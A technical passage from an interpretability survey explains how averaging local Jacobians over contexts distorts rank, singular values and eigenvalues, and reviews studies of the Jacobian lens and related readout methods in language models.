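Researchers often summarise a matrix by a few numbers. The rank is the number of independent directions in its output. The singular values are the factors by which it scales inputs along a particular set of perpendicular directions, listed from largest to smallest. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales a vector that it does not turn. A pair of complex eigenvalues represents rotation in a plane combined with stretching or shrinking.

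Averaging can change any of these summaries. Each row of the table averages two small matrices with equal weight, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors.

| The two matrices | Rank, each → mean | Singular values, each → mean | Eigenvalues, each → mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations by $+60$ and $-60$ degrees | 2 → 2 | 1, 1 → 0.5, 0.5 | $0.5 \pm 0.87i$ → 0.5, 0.5 |
| One sends $e_1$ to $e_2$, the other $e_2$ to $e_1$; each removes the other direction | 1 → 2 | 1, 0 → 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 → $+0.5$, $-0.5$ |
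| One sends $e_1$ to $2e_2$, the other $e_2$ to $-2e_1$; each removes the other direction | 1 → 2 | 2, 0 → 1, 1 | 0, 0 → $+i$, $-i$ |
| Both keep $e_1$; one keeps $e_2$ and the other reverses it | 2 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1, 0 | 1 and $\pm 1$ → 1, 0 |

In the third row, neither matrix rotates anything, but their mean is a rotation by 90 degrees. These changes all occur because each matrix has its own singular directions and eigenvectors, while the mean has only one set for all the matrices. A matrix's singular values measure gains along its singular directions, and its eigenvalues belong to its eigenvectors, the directions it leaves unturned.

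A few properties of the individual Jacobians do constrain their mean. The sum of the mean's eigenvalues is the average of the individual sums, because each sum equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The largest singular value of the mean can't exceed the average of the individual largest values, because $\|\bar{J}v\|$ is never greater than the average of $\|J_c v\|$, but it can be as small as zero.

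Averaging can flatten the singular values even when all the matrices share the same input and output directions, as in the construction by Ostrow and colleagues mentioned earlier. Its list of gains is $s_j = e^{-\beta j}$ for $j = 1, \dots, d$, and each matrix has the form

$$X_i = U P_i S P_i^{\top} V^{\top}$$

Here $S$ has the gains on its diagonal, $P_i$ shuffles them, and $U$ and $V$ hold the shared output and input directions. Every $X_i$ has the same singular values. The mean's gain along a given direction is the average of $N$ random draws from the list of gains, so its expected value is the list's average, $\bar{s}$, and its variance is the list's variance divided by $N$. As $N$ grows, the mean approaches $\bar{s}\,UV^{\top}$, which has the same gain in every direction.

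With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the largest gain in each matrix is 0.90 and the smallest is nearly zero. In the limit, all 1,000 gains of the mean are 0.0095, and the retained share is 0.02. Each matrix transmits a few dozen directions well and blocks the rest, but anyone who saw only the mean would conclude that the model transmits all directions equally.

Averaging can also make the list of gains steeper, as in the last row of the table, where two equal gains become 1 and 0. Which of the two effects occurs depends on whether contexts differ in which directions are strong or in where those directions are mapped. Theory alone can't determine which occurs in a trained model.

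### 768 local Jacobians and their mean

Ostrow and colleagues compared individual Jacobians with their mean in the same four open models they used to measure coherence. They drew six prompts from each of 16 datasets, which included Wikipedia in English, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Swahili, three kinds of code, two kinds of mathematical text, and dialogues, news, poems, contracts and recipes. They computed exact Jacobians at eight positions in each prompt, which gave 768 matrices per model. Each matrix mapped changes in the middle layer to changes in the last layer at a lag of one token.

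For each matrix, Ostrow and colleagues took the logarithms of the 100 largest singular values and normalised them. They then used principal component analysis to reduce the 768 lists to two dimensions, and plotted the mean Jacobian's list in the same picture. In a second pair of pictures, they compared the 100-dimensional spaces spanned by the leading input and output directions. They present the pictures as showing that the mean can differ grossly from the individual matrices.

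A projection of this kind never increases distances, so if the mean lies far from the other points in the picture, its list of singular values is also far from theirs. Closeness in the picture is much weaker evidence of similarity, because Ostrow and colleagues fitted the two axes to the individual matrices alone. The axes therefore capture differences among those matrices, and if the mean's list differed in some other way, the picture would not show it.

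Singular values also contain no information about directions. Two contexts can have identical singular values and send every input to different outputs, as the two rotations do. A mean far from every individual matrix doesn't imply that there are regimes, because the evenly spread rotations also have such a mean, as do matrices that differ only by independent noise.

The pictures of leading directions have a different limitation. Two unrelated 100-dimensional spaces in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream are about 98% as far apart as they could be. If many contexts were this unrelated, nearly all pairs would be about equally far apart. A flat picture can show at most three points at equal distances from each other, so apparent groups or gaps could then come from the projection.

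Comparing Jacobians within and between the 16 datasets would be a natural way to test for regimes, but Ostrow and colleagues report no such comparison and drew all the individual Jacobians in one colour. The comparison would have to account for each prompt contributing eight Jacobians. Even if every prompt had its own characteristic map and the datasets made no difference, about 16% of the spread would fall between datasets by chance.

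### Multiplying means

Within one context, the Jacobian across two layers is the product of the two layers' Jacobians, by the chain rule. But the mean Jacobian across both layers generally differs from the product of the layers' mean Jacobians. Suppose a path passes through one gate in each layer, and both gates are open (gain 1) in the same half of the contexts and closed (gain 0) in the rest. The mean gain of the whole path is 0.5. The mean gain of each layer is also 0.5, so the product of the means is 0.25.

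If the gates are never open at the same time, the end-to-end gain is always zero, but the product of the means is still 0.25. The two agree only when the gates are uncorrelated. For whole matrices, with $A_c$ for the first layer and $B_c$ for the second,

$$\mathbb{E}[B_c A_c] = \bar{B}\bar{A} + \mathbb{E}\big[(B_c - \bar{B})(A_c - \bar{A})\big]$$

Regimes are a likely cause of this correlation, because one property of a text, such as its language, can open gates in many layers at once. The error then grows with depth. If ten gates all open in the same half of the contexts, their mean end-to-end gain is 0.5, but the product of their ten means is about 0.001.

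The product of the layers' mean Jacobians can even have the opposite sign from the mean Jacobian of the layers combined. Suppose each of two layers rotates the plane by 60 degrees, both to the left in half the contexts and both to the right in the other half. Each layer's mean is $0.5\,I$, so the product of the means is $+0.25\,I$. The two layers together rotate the plane by 120 degrees in one direction or the other, and the mean of those two rotations is $-0.5\,I$.

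The Jacobian lens avoids this error because it averages derivatives of the final layer with respect to the source layer. Multiplying averaged maps for successive layers reintroduces the error, as does dividing one lens matrix by another to isolate the layers in between.

### A study of averaged layer maps

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, analysed each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B separately. For each of 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text, they recorded the activation at the last token and passed it through an isolated copy of each layer as if it were the only token. This gave 1,000 exact Jacobians per layer. They computed some quantities from each Jacobian and others from their mean.

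| Finding in Llama 3.1 8B | Computed from |
|---|---|
| The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value is about $10^6$ in early layers, $10^2$ to $10^3$ in the middle, and $10^5$ to $10^6$ in late layers | Each sample's Jacobian |
| About 98% of eigenvalues are complex | Mean Jacobian of each layer |
| The overlap between leading input and output directions rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29 | Mean Jacobian of each layer |
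| The full stack of layers transmits about seven effective directions | Product of the layer means |

The first finding does not depend on averaging, since the figures are medians over samples. Fernando and Guitchounts take the complex eigenvalues as a sign that the model moves information through rotations at every depth. But a mean can rotate when none of its members do, as the third row of the earlier table shows. More importantly, the figure of 98% is unremarkable. In a matrix of the same size filled with independent normal random numbers, nearly 99% of the eigenvalues are complex on average, with only about 51 of the 4,096 real. The individual Jacobians probably have mostly complex eigenvalues too, but that would be little evidence of what the model has learned.

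The overlap in the third finding is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 when the input and output directions are unrelated. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that layers change from mainly rotating to nearly symmetric with depth. Their conclusion about early layers carries over from the mean to at least some contexts. A mean of symmetric matrices is always symmetric, so if the mean is far from symmetric, some of the individual Jacobians must be too.

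The late-layer half does not carry over in the same way, because averaging preserves the identity matrix that the direct route contributes to each layer's Jacobian but shrinks the learned part, which varies with the context. If the two are equal in size in the mean and the learned part has a retained share of 0.25, the learned part is twice the size of the identity in a typical context. The mean looks more symmetric than the individual maps because averaging has removed much of the learned part that made them asymmetric.

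The fourth finding depends on the mean twice, because it comes from averaging each layer's Jacobian and then multiplying the averages. It uses effective rank, which counts how many directions carry most of the squared gain. For the full stack of the OLMo model, effective rank was about 326 before training and about 42 after. Fernando and Guitchounts infer that training creates a bottleneck, which limits how many independent features any single forward pass can carry.

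A product of means can't establish a limit for a single pass. If contexts send the same input in opposing directions, the mean blocks that input even though each context transmits it. Golden's linear maps, which are computed for one input at a time with the gates held fixed, provide some independent support for a bottleneck. Fernando and Guitchounts report that these maps also had a very low effective dimension, about 1 to 3 in Llama 3.2 3B. Still, different contexts could each transmit a different handful of directions, in which case the model as a whole would use many more than seven.

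Fernando and Guitchounts also edited the layer means to find the cause of the bottleneck. They split each mean into a part that contains its eigenvalues and a remainder that feeds some directions into others. Removing the remainder from every layer raised the effective rank in Llama from 7.1 to 45.4, with similar increases in the other two models. The remainder therefore narrows the product of the averaged matrices. They did not run the language model with the edit, so the experiment does not show whether the same structure narrows the path in individual contexts.

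The single-token setup also limits all of these results. With only one token to attend to, every attention weight is 1, so the gates that depend most on the surrounding text can't vary. The samples differ only through the normalisation layers and the feed-forward gates. In full prompts, the local Jacobians could vary much more.

### Linear regions and the polytope lens

The idea that a network applies different linear maps in different regions is older than the Jacobian lens. In a network built only from matrix multiplications and ReLU neurons, each neuron is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off, the whole network is a single linear map plus a constant. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides, because each neuron's state amounts to linear inequalities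 on the input, which together define the polytope.

The local Jacobian is constant within each polytope, so each polytope is a regime with zero internal spread. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposed using these regions as the units for interpreting a network instead of single neurons or directions.

There are usually too many regions to study one by one. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to $2^{300}$ activation patterns, and *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, notes that the number of regions may grow exponentially with depth. In a large network, 1,000 prompts could easily fall into 1,000 different regions. A useful regime would have to combine many regions with similar maps, and the theorem does not guarantee that such groups exist.

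Most current language models don't have exact regions, because their attention weights, normalisation layers and SiLU gates change smoothly with the input. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), Golden points out that such a model's map is not piecewise linear and has an exact linear equivalent only at each individual input. Regimes in these models can therefore only be approximate.

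### Evidence for regimes in language models

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) compares Jacobians of single layers in pairs. Each pair's score measures how closely the leading output directions match, weighted by singular value, and a perfect match scores 1. In Gemma-2-2B, 50 Jacobians from prompts about different concepts scored around 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in the middle layers. For prompts that were all about clouds, the scores were more consistent across layers, and the middle layers scored around 0.5.

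They also mixed pairs of datasets, such as code with general prompts in Japanese, or code with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Jacobians matched better within each dataset than across the two, which is what regimes would produce. But the match across datasets was still well above chance, so the datasets also had much in common.

The score is a weak test for regimes because it ignores the input directions. Two matrices score 1 if they respond to different input directions but produce the same output directions with the same gains. A matrix and its negative also score 1, as do rotations by $+60$ and $-60$ degrees. Single-layer Jacobians all contain the identity matrix, which may also raise the scores. Skifstad and colleagues wanted to know whether one set of linear maps could be used to steer many prompts, and they did not test whether the Jacobians fall into separate groups.

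*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct result by fitting Jacobian lenses separately on English and Chinese web text and using them to read the same activations. On Ministral-3-8B, it fitted two lenses per language, each on a different set of 100 texts, to measure how much the choice of texts matters within a language. The table gives the percentage of 80 prompts on which two lenses ranked different tokens first.

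| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| English and English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Chinese and Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

Sampling noise can't explain a gap this large, so the two languages have different mean Jacobians. Results were similar on Qwen3.5-9B, where English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51% to 80% of prompts. English and German lenses disagreed on up to 87%, even though the two languages share a script. Fitting on 300 texts instead of 100 made little difference.

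Some of the disagreements resemble the example with "yen" and "Tokyo". For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens showed "London" at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, and the Chinese lens showed the Chinese word for London. He et al. split each token's score into contributions from a set of features shared by the whole vocabulary, and the same feature contributed most to both words. At that layer, the two lenses had different top tokens on 51% of prompts but the same leading feature on 75%. Comparing top tokens therefore makes the two maps look more different than they are.

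Groups of contexts can also have different mean gains and still largely overlap. Suppose a path's gain has mean 1 in English texts and mean 3 in Chinese texts, with a standard deviation of 5 in both. A hundred texts per language would usually be enough to detect the difference, but only about 4% of the total variance would lie between the languages, so a separate map for each language would predict individual contexts hardly better than a single map. He and colleagues compared only averaged maps, so their results don't show how much of the variance lies within each language.

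The evidence therefore doesn't show that local Jacobians cluster by language, domain or task, although their mean clearly depends on language. The J++-lens sorts activations into eight clusters before averaging, but this doesn't show that the Jacobians cluster. Similar activations need not have similar Jacobians, and a clustering method set to produce eight groups will return eight whether or not the data contain them.

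The language of the words in a readout can reflect the texts used to fit the lens, which matters for one prominent use of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues found English words in the readout of a Chinese prompt and interpreted them as evidence that the model's intermediate computation was in English. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, He and colleagues found that on 39 of 80 prompts the same activations gave a readout mostly in Latin script with the English lens and mostly in Chinese script with the Chinese lens. This split was less common with 300 fitting texts, and it was absent for numbers and proper names that are written the same way in both languages.

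## Averaged and exact local maps compared in trained models

The information lost by averaging matters in practice only if users of the map need it. The most direct test is to read the same activations with both the averaged Jacobian and the prompt's exact local Jacobian. Mackey and colleagues made this comparison in Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B.

### One activation, two maps

The averaged map came from 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text. For the local map, Mackey and colleagues computed a new Jacobian at every test activation and multiplied it by that same activation. They read every fourth layer from layer 8 to layer 24, and also layer 28 in OLMo. The prompts came from six suites that Gurnee and colleagues had built for the Jacobian lens. In each prompt, the model should represent a known target concept:

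- Two-step questions: the unstated intermediate fact.
- Arithmetic: an intermediate result.
- Multilingual prompts: the language, or the meaning of a foreign word.
- Typos: the correct spelling of a misspelled word.
- Poetry: a rhyming word for the next line of a couplet.
- Associations: an emotion, genre or other abstract idea that the text suggests without naming.

The comparison uses four measures. An item's best rank is the highest position that a target token reaches in the readout at any of the layers, where 1 is the top. Each suite's score is the median best rank of its items, and the overall score is the mean of the six medians. Pass@k is the share of items with a best rank of k or better. The KL divergence, $\sum p \log(p/q)$, measures how far the readout's probabilities $q$ are from the model's actual next-token probabilities $p$, and is zero when the two agree. Cosine similarity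 compares the direction of the mapped vector with that of the model's actual output.

| Model | Map | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Mean of median ranks | KL divergence | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Averaged | 0.195 | 0.407 | 462 | 10.4 | 0.405 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Local | 0.295 | 0.414 | 466 | 6.8 | 0.373 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Averaged | 0.204 | 0.507 | 251 | 7.3 | 0.485 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Local | 0.286 | 0.393 | 461 | 4.1 | 0.402 |
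| LLaMA-3.2 3B | Averaged | 0.305 | 0.604 | 24 | 4.7 | 0.606 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | Local | 0.238 | 0.483 | 187 | 3.3 | 0.520 |

The local map comes closer to the output probabilities in all three models, but neither map predicts them well. If the model is almost certain of one token, a divergence of 6.8 means the readout gives that token a probability of about 1 in 900, and 10.4 means about 1 in 33,000. A uniform distribution over Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a divergence of at most 11.9.

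Cosine similarity favours the averaged map because it weights each component by its size, even if that component hardly affects which token is likely. Suppose the true output is $(3, 1)$ and only the second number affects the choice of token. The prediction $(3, -1)$ favours the wrong token but has a cosine similarity of 0.8, compared with 0.32 for $(0, 1)$, which favours the right token.

The two maps look equally good in Qwen by overall rank score, but a single suite largely determines that score. The table gives the median best rank in each suite.

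| Suite | Qwen, averaged | Qwen, local | OLMo, averaged | OLMo, local | LLaMA, averaged | LLaMA, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 5 | 45 | 15 | 74 | 16 | 18 |
| Arithmetic | 35 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Multilingual | 6 | 53 | 9 | 89 | 3 | 23 |
| Typos | 65.5 | 194.5 | 14.5 | 353 | 2 | 98.5 |
| Poetry | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Associations | 2,658 | 2,502.5 | 1,461.5 | 2,247.5 | 114.5 | 980.5 |

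Associations contribute 80% to 97% of every overall score. In Qwen, both maps fail on them. Mackey and colleagues fitted a second averaged lens on 2,000 passages for another experiment, and its median on Qwen's associations was 2,233. Refitting the averaged lens therefore changed the result more than switching to the local map did. Without associations, the mean of the medians is 23 for the averaged map and 59 for the local one in Qwen, 9 and 104 in OLMo, and 6 and 29 in LLaMA, so the averaged map ranks most target concepts better in all three models.

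Arithmetic is the clear exception, and it may explain why the local map has the higher pass@1 in OLMo. The suites count equally, and the local map ranked the right number first in at least 13 of the 25 arithmetic items. If the averaged map never did so, this suite alone would produce a gap of 0.087, slightly more than the actual gap of 0.082.

### Noise or missing computation

Mackey and colleagues suggest that local Jacobians do worse because prompt-specific information "adds noise to the signal", in which case averaging improves the readout. Alternatively, averaging may remove computation that the model performs and that some tasks need.

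The local map may rank target concepts lower largely because it captures accurate information about the prompt. In the earlier question about what lies north of the Space Needle's state, a small push along the Seattle direction should move the output towards "Canada". An accurate local map includes that effect, so it can match the model's output better while ranking "Seattle" lower. This could explain why the local map has a lower KL divergence but does worse on two-step questions. The target concepts in these suites are chosen to differ from the model's next token, which puts a map that follows the computation through to the answer at a disadvantage.

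A comparison with the logit lens weakens the evidence from arithmetic, which otherwise looks like the best evidence that averaging removes something useful. The logit lens, whose map contains no information about the prompt, had a median rank on arithmetic of 3 in Qwen and 1 in OLMo, nearly the same as the local map's, so reading the number correctly in those two models does not require a prompt-specific map. The local map (3) clearly beat both the logit lens (18) and the averaged map (7) only in LLaMA.

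The averaged map itself also did better on arithmetic in some models when Mackey and colleagues gave it only part of the activation. They split each activation into a component along the directions in which activations vary locally and a remainder. The target number's median rank under the averaged map improved from 35 to 6 in Qwen with the first component alone, and from 7 to 3 in OLMo with the remainder alone. Neither component helped in LLaMA. So in Qwen and OLMo, the averaged map had kept most of what was needed to find the number, but other parts of the activation interfered.

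A local map from an arithmetic prompt might also improve the rank of the correct intermediate result by promoting all number words, since they make up a small part of the vocabulary. The median ranks can't show whether the map does this or singles out the correct number, because they don't include the ranks of the wrong numbers.

The local readout has a further handicap that has nothing to do with noise. Multiplying a local Jacobian by its own activation gives the effect of making that activation slightly longer:

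$$J_h h = \frac{d}{d\varepsilon} f\big((1+\varepsilon)h\big)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}$$

In LLaMA and Qwen, each attention or feed-forward block normalises its input, so the first block after the source layer does not respond to a change in length. Consider a model with just one such block, $f(h) = h + M h/\|h\|$, where $M$ is a fixed matrix. Suppose the activation is $e_1$ in half the contexts and $e_2$ in the other half, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors in a plane. For the activation $e_1$:

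| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| True output | $e_1 + M e_1$ |
| Local readout | $e_1$ |
| Averaged readout | $e_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} M e_1$ |

The local readout contains none of the block's contribution. The averaged readout contains half of it, because the Jacobian from the other context responds to a change along $e_1$. The averaged map therefore predicts the whole output better here, although the local map is exact for small changes.

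The effect is less extreme in a deep network, where later blocks do respond because the original activation is only part of their input. The argument does not apply directly to OLMo-2, which normalises the output of each block instead of its input. OLMo-2's local map still did much worse than the averaged one on four of the six suites, so the handicap can't be the whole explanation.

The comparison mostly favours averaging for reading intermediate concepts, but it doesn't show that the averaged map describes each prompt's computation well. The KL results suggest that the averaged map leaves out information about how the prompt uses a concept, which someone would need to predict the effect of an intervention.

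### Averaging within one relation

Between an average over general text and a map for a single prompt lies an average over related prompts. Hernandez and colleagues tried this in 2023 with their maps for individual relations. They approximated the model's answer representation $o$ from the subject representation $s$ as

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

where $W$ is the mean Jacobian over eight examples, $b$ is the mean of $o - Ws$ over the same examples, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor.

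Such a formula has to be tested on new subjects, because at the subject where a local Jacobian $J$ was computed, the constant $o - Js$ makes the formula exact for any function. On new subjects, the averaged map's predictions mostly matched the model's answers for almost half of the relations. Hernandez and colleagues also found many relations for which the model answered correctly but no such linear map reproduced its answers. Those failures could come from disagreement between the examples or from curvature between one subject and the next, and the success rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

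Setting the scaling factor $\beta$ to 2.25 clearly improved the predictions in GPT-J, so much of the error was in the size of the change relative to the constant $b$. A single factor can compensate for shrinkage that affects all paths equally, but it can't restore a cancelled path or separate two regimes, because both losses change the direction of the output.

The Jacobian lens later widened the set of contexts to general text and dropped both $\beta$ and $b$. In 2026, Rohweder and colleagues narrowed the set again, to entities of one type, but did not fix the relation in advance.

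### Variants of the Jacobian lens

In an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used two tests to see how much the design of the average matters in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The readout test measures how often a required intermediate concept appears among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and combines the results for many values of $k$ into one score. The causal test removes the concept's lens direction from the activations and measures how much the model's output changes.

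| Variant | Result | Loss that it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 prompts | Better than the logit lens from 10 prompts; modest gains after that | Mixture, if lenses from different prompts read the same activation differently |
| Effects on the present token only | Only slightly better than the logit lens | Cancellation across lags |
| Attention weights held fixed | Similar readout; sometimes a larger causal effect | Cancellation in the path through the attention weights |
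| Median instead of mean | Similar results | Distortion by a few contexts with very high gain |
| Narrower text or fewer positions | No meaningful improvement | Shrinkage of paths that are open only in some texts |

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which Anthropic requested, describes the lens fitted on one prompt as "pretty respectable" and the one fitted on ten as almost as good as the full version. The reviewer's team replicated many of the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts. They also fitted a lens for a 397-billion-parameter model on four prompts, which took about an hour on eight GPUs and gave reasonable results.

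Even a lens computed from one prompt is an average, because the standard procedure takes 6,216 pairs of source and target positions from a 128-token passage. But the lens contains nothing from the prompts it is later used to read. If it still finds their intermediate concepts, the responses behind those readouts must be fairly similar across prompts. Such a result is evidence against strong mixture effects for the concepts tested. It is not much evidence about cancellation either way, because a path whose sign depends on the prompt would be unreliable in a lens from one prompt and nearly absent from a lens from 1,000.

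Restricting the lens to the present token tests whether responses at later positions cancel. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports that the restricted lens lost most of its advantage over the logit lens. If the later responses mostly cancelled, leaving them out should have done little harm, and might even have helped by removing noise. Later positions therefore add useful information on balance, although some directions could still cancel. The readout test may understate what the restricted lens can do, because it counts a concept found at any layer, and many concepts remain visible in late layers, where the logit lens also works. According to the review, Gurnee and colleagues found the restricted lens visibly better than the logit lens in earlier layers.

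Holding the attention weights fixed removes a path whose effect can change sign between contexts, as in the earlier example of a head that distinguishes Anna from Ben. If such effects cancel when averaged, removing the path should barely change the readout, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it barely did. But the same result would follow if the path were weak in every context. They also found a larger causal effect with fixed attention, which is a little more informative because it suggests that the path had been adding noise to the lens directions.

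The median gives a rare path no weight, so its similar performance indicates that the tested concepts do not depend on rare, strong paths. The prompts were not designed to require such paths. Gurnee and colleagues preferred the average to a Jacobian from the test prompt on conceptual grounds, and they compared averaged lenses only with one another, so a path missing from all of them would not show up as a difference.

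### GPT-2

The Jacobian lens has failed in some models and layers, and averaging is an obvious possible cause. One independent replication fitted the lens to GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium and compared it with the logit lens on 60 prompts, using the rank each lens gave to the model's own most likely next token. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. The Jacobian lens did better only at the remaining layer, where the ranks were 220 and 221. Fitting it on 150 passages instead of 30 did not help.

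The logit lens also predicts the next token better than the Jacobian lens in Sonnet 4.5, but Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens was better at showing intermediate concepts in that model. The GPT-2 replication also tested predictions of tokens up to five positions ahead, and the Jacobian lens again did worse. This second result is a more serious problem, because the Jacobian lens averages over later positions. Still, the later tokens in a text are not the same as the intermediate concepts that the lens is meant to find.

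The replication did not compute exact local Jacobians for the test prompts, so it doesn't show that averaging caused the failure. But leaving out the first positions of each passage greatly improved the average median rank in the early layers, from 8,320 with all positions to 1,937 without the first 16 and 408 without the first 32. The first tokens of a passage often have unusually large activations, so a small group of contexts was probably distorting the mean. Even after this correction, the logit lens performed far better, so the distortion accounts for only part of the gap.

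A lens can also score well on rank measures of this kind by showing common tokens regardless of what the activation contains, because those tokens are often the right prediction. When the replication kept only the largest 1% of the averaged matrix's entries, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of 11 layers, but across all 60 prompts it put only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

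### Early layers

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the lens's readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. In their bias analysis, Yan and colleagues attribute this to nonlinearity and non-Gaussian activations. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the lens directions for different tokens lie in a low-dimensional subspace in these layers. Averaging can lower a matrix's rank, but the individual Jacobians might also have low rank, and the lens directions alone aren't enough to tell which is the case.

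The R-lens provides better evidence because it changes how the derivative treats the gates but still averages over contexts. According to *U-Space*, Blank and colleagues fitted R-lenses and Jacobian lenses on identical data, so the choice of contexts can't explain the difference between them. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the token "sushi" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens first showed it at layer 14. On the token "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000.

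The early directions also seem to affect the model's answers. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept lowered accuracy more than removing the corresponding Jacobian-lens or logit-lens direction in nearly all the models tested. The two smaller mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, were exceptions when the removal covered only the first half of the layers.

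Early layers therefore contain readable concepts that an average over general text can find, so averaging does not make early readouts impossible. Averaging could still contribute to the ordinary lens's failure, because the derivatives that the R-lens removes depend strongly on the context. Removing them could help by making the local maps agree better before averaging, or by correcting an error already present in each local map, and the R-lens's success is compatible with both explanations.

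### Looped transformers

Looped transformers run the same layers several times in one forward pass. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125, which runs a core of four layers 16 times. They treated each use of a layer as a separate layer and fitted lenses on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In Ouro, a lens aimed at the final output showed punctuation throughout the first three loops.

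Wang and Reid attribute the map's general weakening with distance to averaging. They divide a map's Frobenius norm by $\sqrt{d}$, so that the identity matrix has a norm of 1. Close to the target, Jacobians from individual prompts in Ouro have norms of about 1.3 to 1.5, and their mean has a norm of 1.24. If these figures describe the same layers, the mean retains 68% to 91% of the squared norm. More than one loop away, the mean's norm is only 0.13 to 0.3. If the individual Jacobians' norms stayed the same over that distance, the mean would retain about 1% to 5% of the squared norm. If they shrank too, cancellation would account for less of the decline.

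A weak mean map can still preserve a concept. Wang and Reid used a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, which requires the model to identify Italy. They took an activation that represented Italy, mapped it to a later layer that also represented Italy, and checked whether the concept was still recognisable.

| Averaged map | Layers crossed | Cosine similarity with the actual later activation | Italy recognisable |
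|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, within one loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, from the second loop to the third | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

The map across Ouro's loop boundary matches the later activation better overall than the Qwen map does, yet it loses the concept, so general weakening can't explain the loss. Wang and Reid point to Ouro's training, which requires the model to predict the next token at the end of every loop. They argue that each loop converts its results into a token-based form and the next loop converts them back through a nonlinear computation.

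When they aimed each lens at the end of its own loop, Italy appeared from the second loop onwards. These lenses used the same 1,000 passages, so averaging over those contexts does not by itself hide the concept. Averaging could still cause the failure across the boundary if the conversion works differently in each prompt. Testing that would require the exact local map of the riddle, but Wang and Reid compared only averaged maps.

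They also tested whether the mean map over a long stretch of layers points in the same direction as the product of the mean maps over its two parts. The cosine similarity was 0.94 to 1.00 when they split Ouro at the end of a loop, 0.69 to 0.95 in Qwen, and 0.25 to 0.84 in Huginn. Low values mean the maps for the two parts vary together across contexts, as they would if the same regimes affected both. High values are less informative, because cosine similarity ignores size. In the earlier example of ten gates that all open in the same half of the contexts, the product of the means is about 500 times too small, but the cosine similarity is still 1.

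In Huginn, a lens can read a concept only up to about two passes through the core before its target. This limit comes partly from the model itself. Huginn receives the encoded prompt again at every pass. Wang and Reid replaced this input partway through with the encoding of a prompt that differed by one word. The model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, and the old answer faded from the readout within about two passes. The model's state therefore seems to hold information for about as long as the averaged map can follow it, and an exact local map would probably lose the concept over longer distances too.

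## How to check an averaged map and what to report when it fails

Several of the experiments above compared only averaged maps, so they can't distinguish cancellation from an effect that is weak in every context. Measuring local responses on a modest number of new prompts would often distinguish the two, and it takes far less computation than fitting a lens.

### Local responses on new prompts

The check has five steps:

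1. Write down what the map averages over: the layers, the corpus, the lags, the weighting of positions and any positions left out.
2. Choose the input directions to test. Add some random directions and some along which activations vary strongly, because the lens's own leading directions have a large mean response by construction.
3. Draw new contexts from prompts that played no part in fitting the map or choosing the directions.
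4. Compute the response $J_c v$ for each direction $v$ in each new context.
5. Report the retained share, the context coherence, the evenness of gain and the full distribution of responses.

The fourth step can use forward-mode differentiation instead of computing whole Jacobians. This method carries a small change along $v$ through the network together with the ordinary activations, so a single pass gives the response at every later position. Testing 50 directions in 80 contexts, as Ostrow and colleagues did, takes 4,000 such passes. By comparison, fitting a lens takes one backward pass per output coordinate for each prompt, or about 2.3 million for Gemma-2-2B and 1,000 prompts.

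*Anthropic's J Lens*, a LessWrong post on the engineering of the lens, measured how long fitting takes for GPT-2 medium. On one L4 GPU, each prompt took 22.4 seconds, and the full recipe of 1,000 prompts would take about 6.7 hours. The time depends on the earliest layer fitted, because a backward pass to that layer also goes through the later ones, which then need no extra passes.

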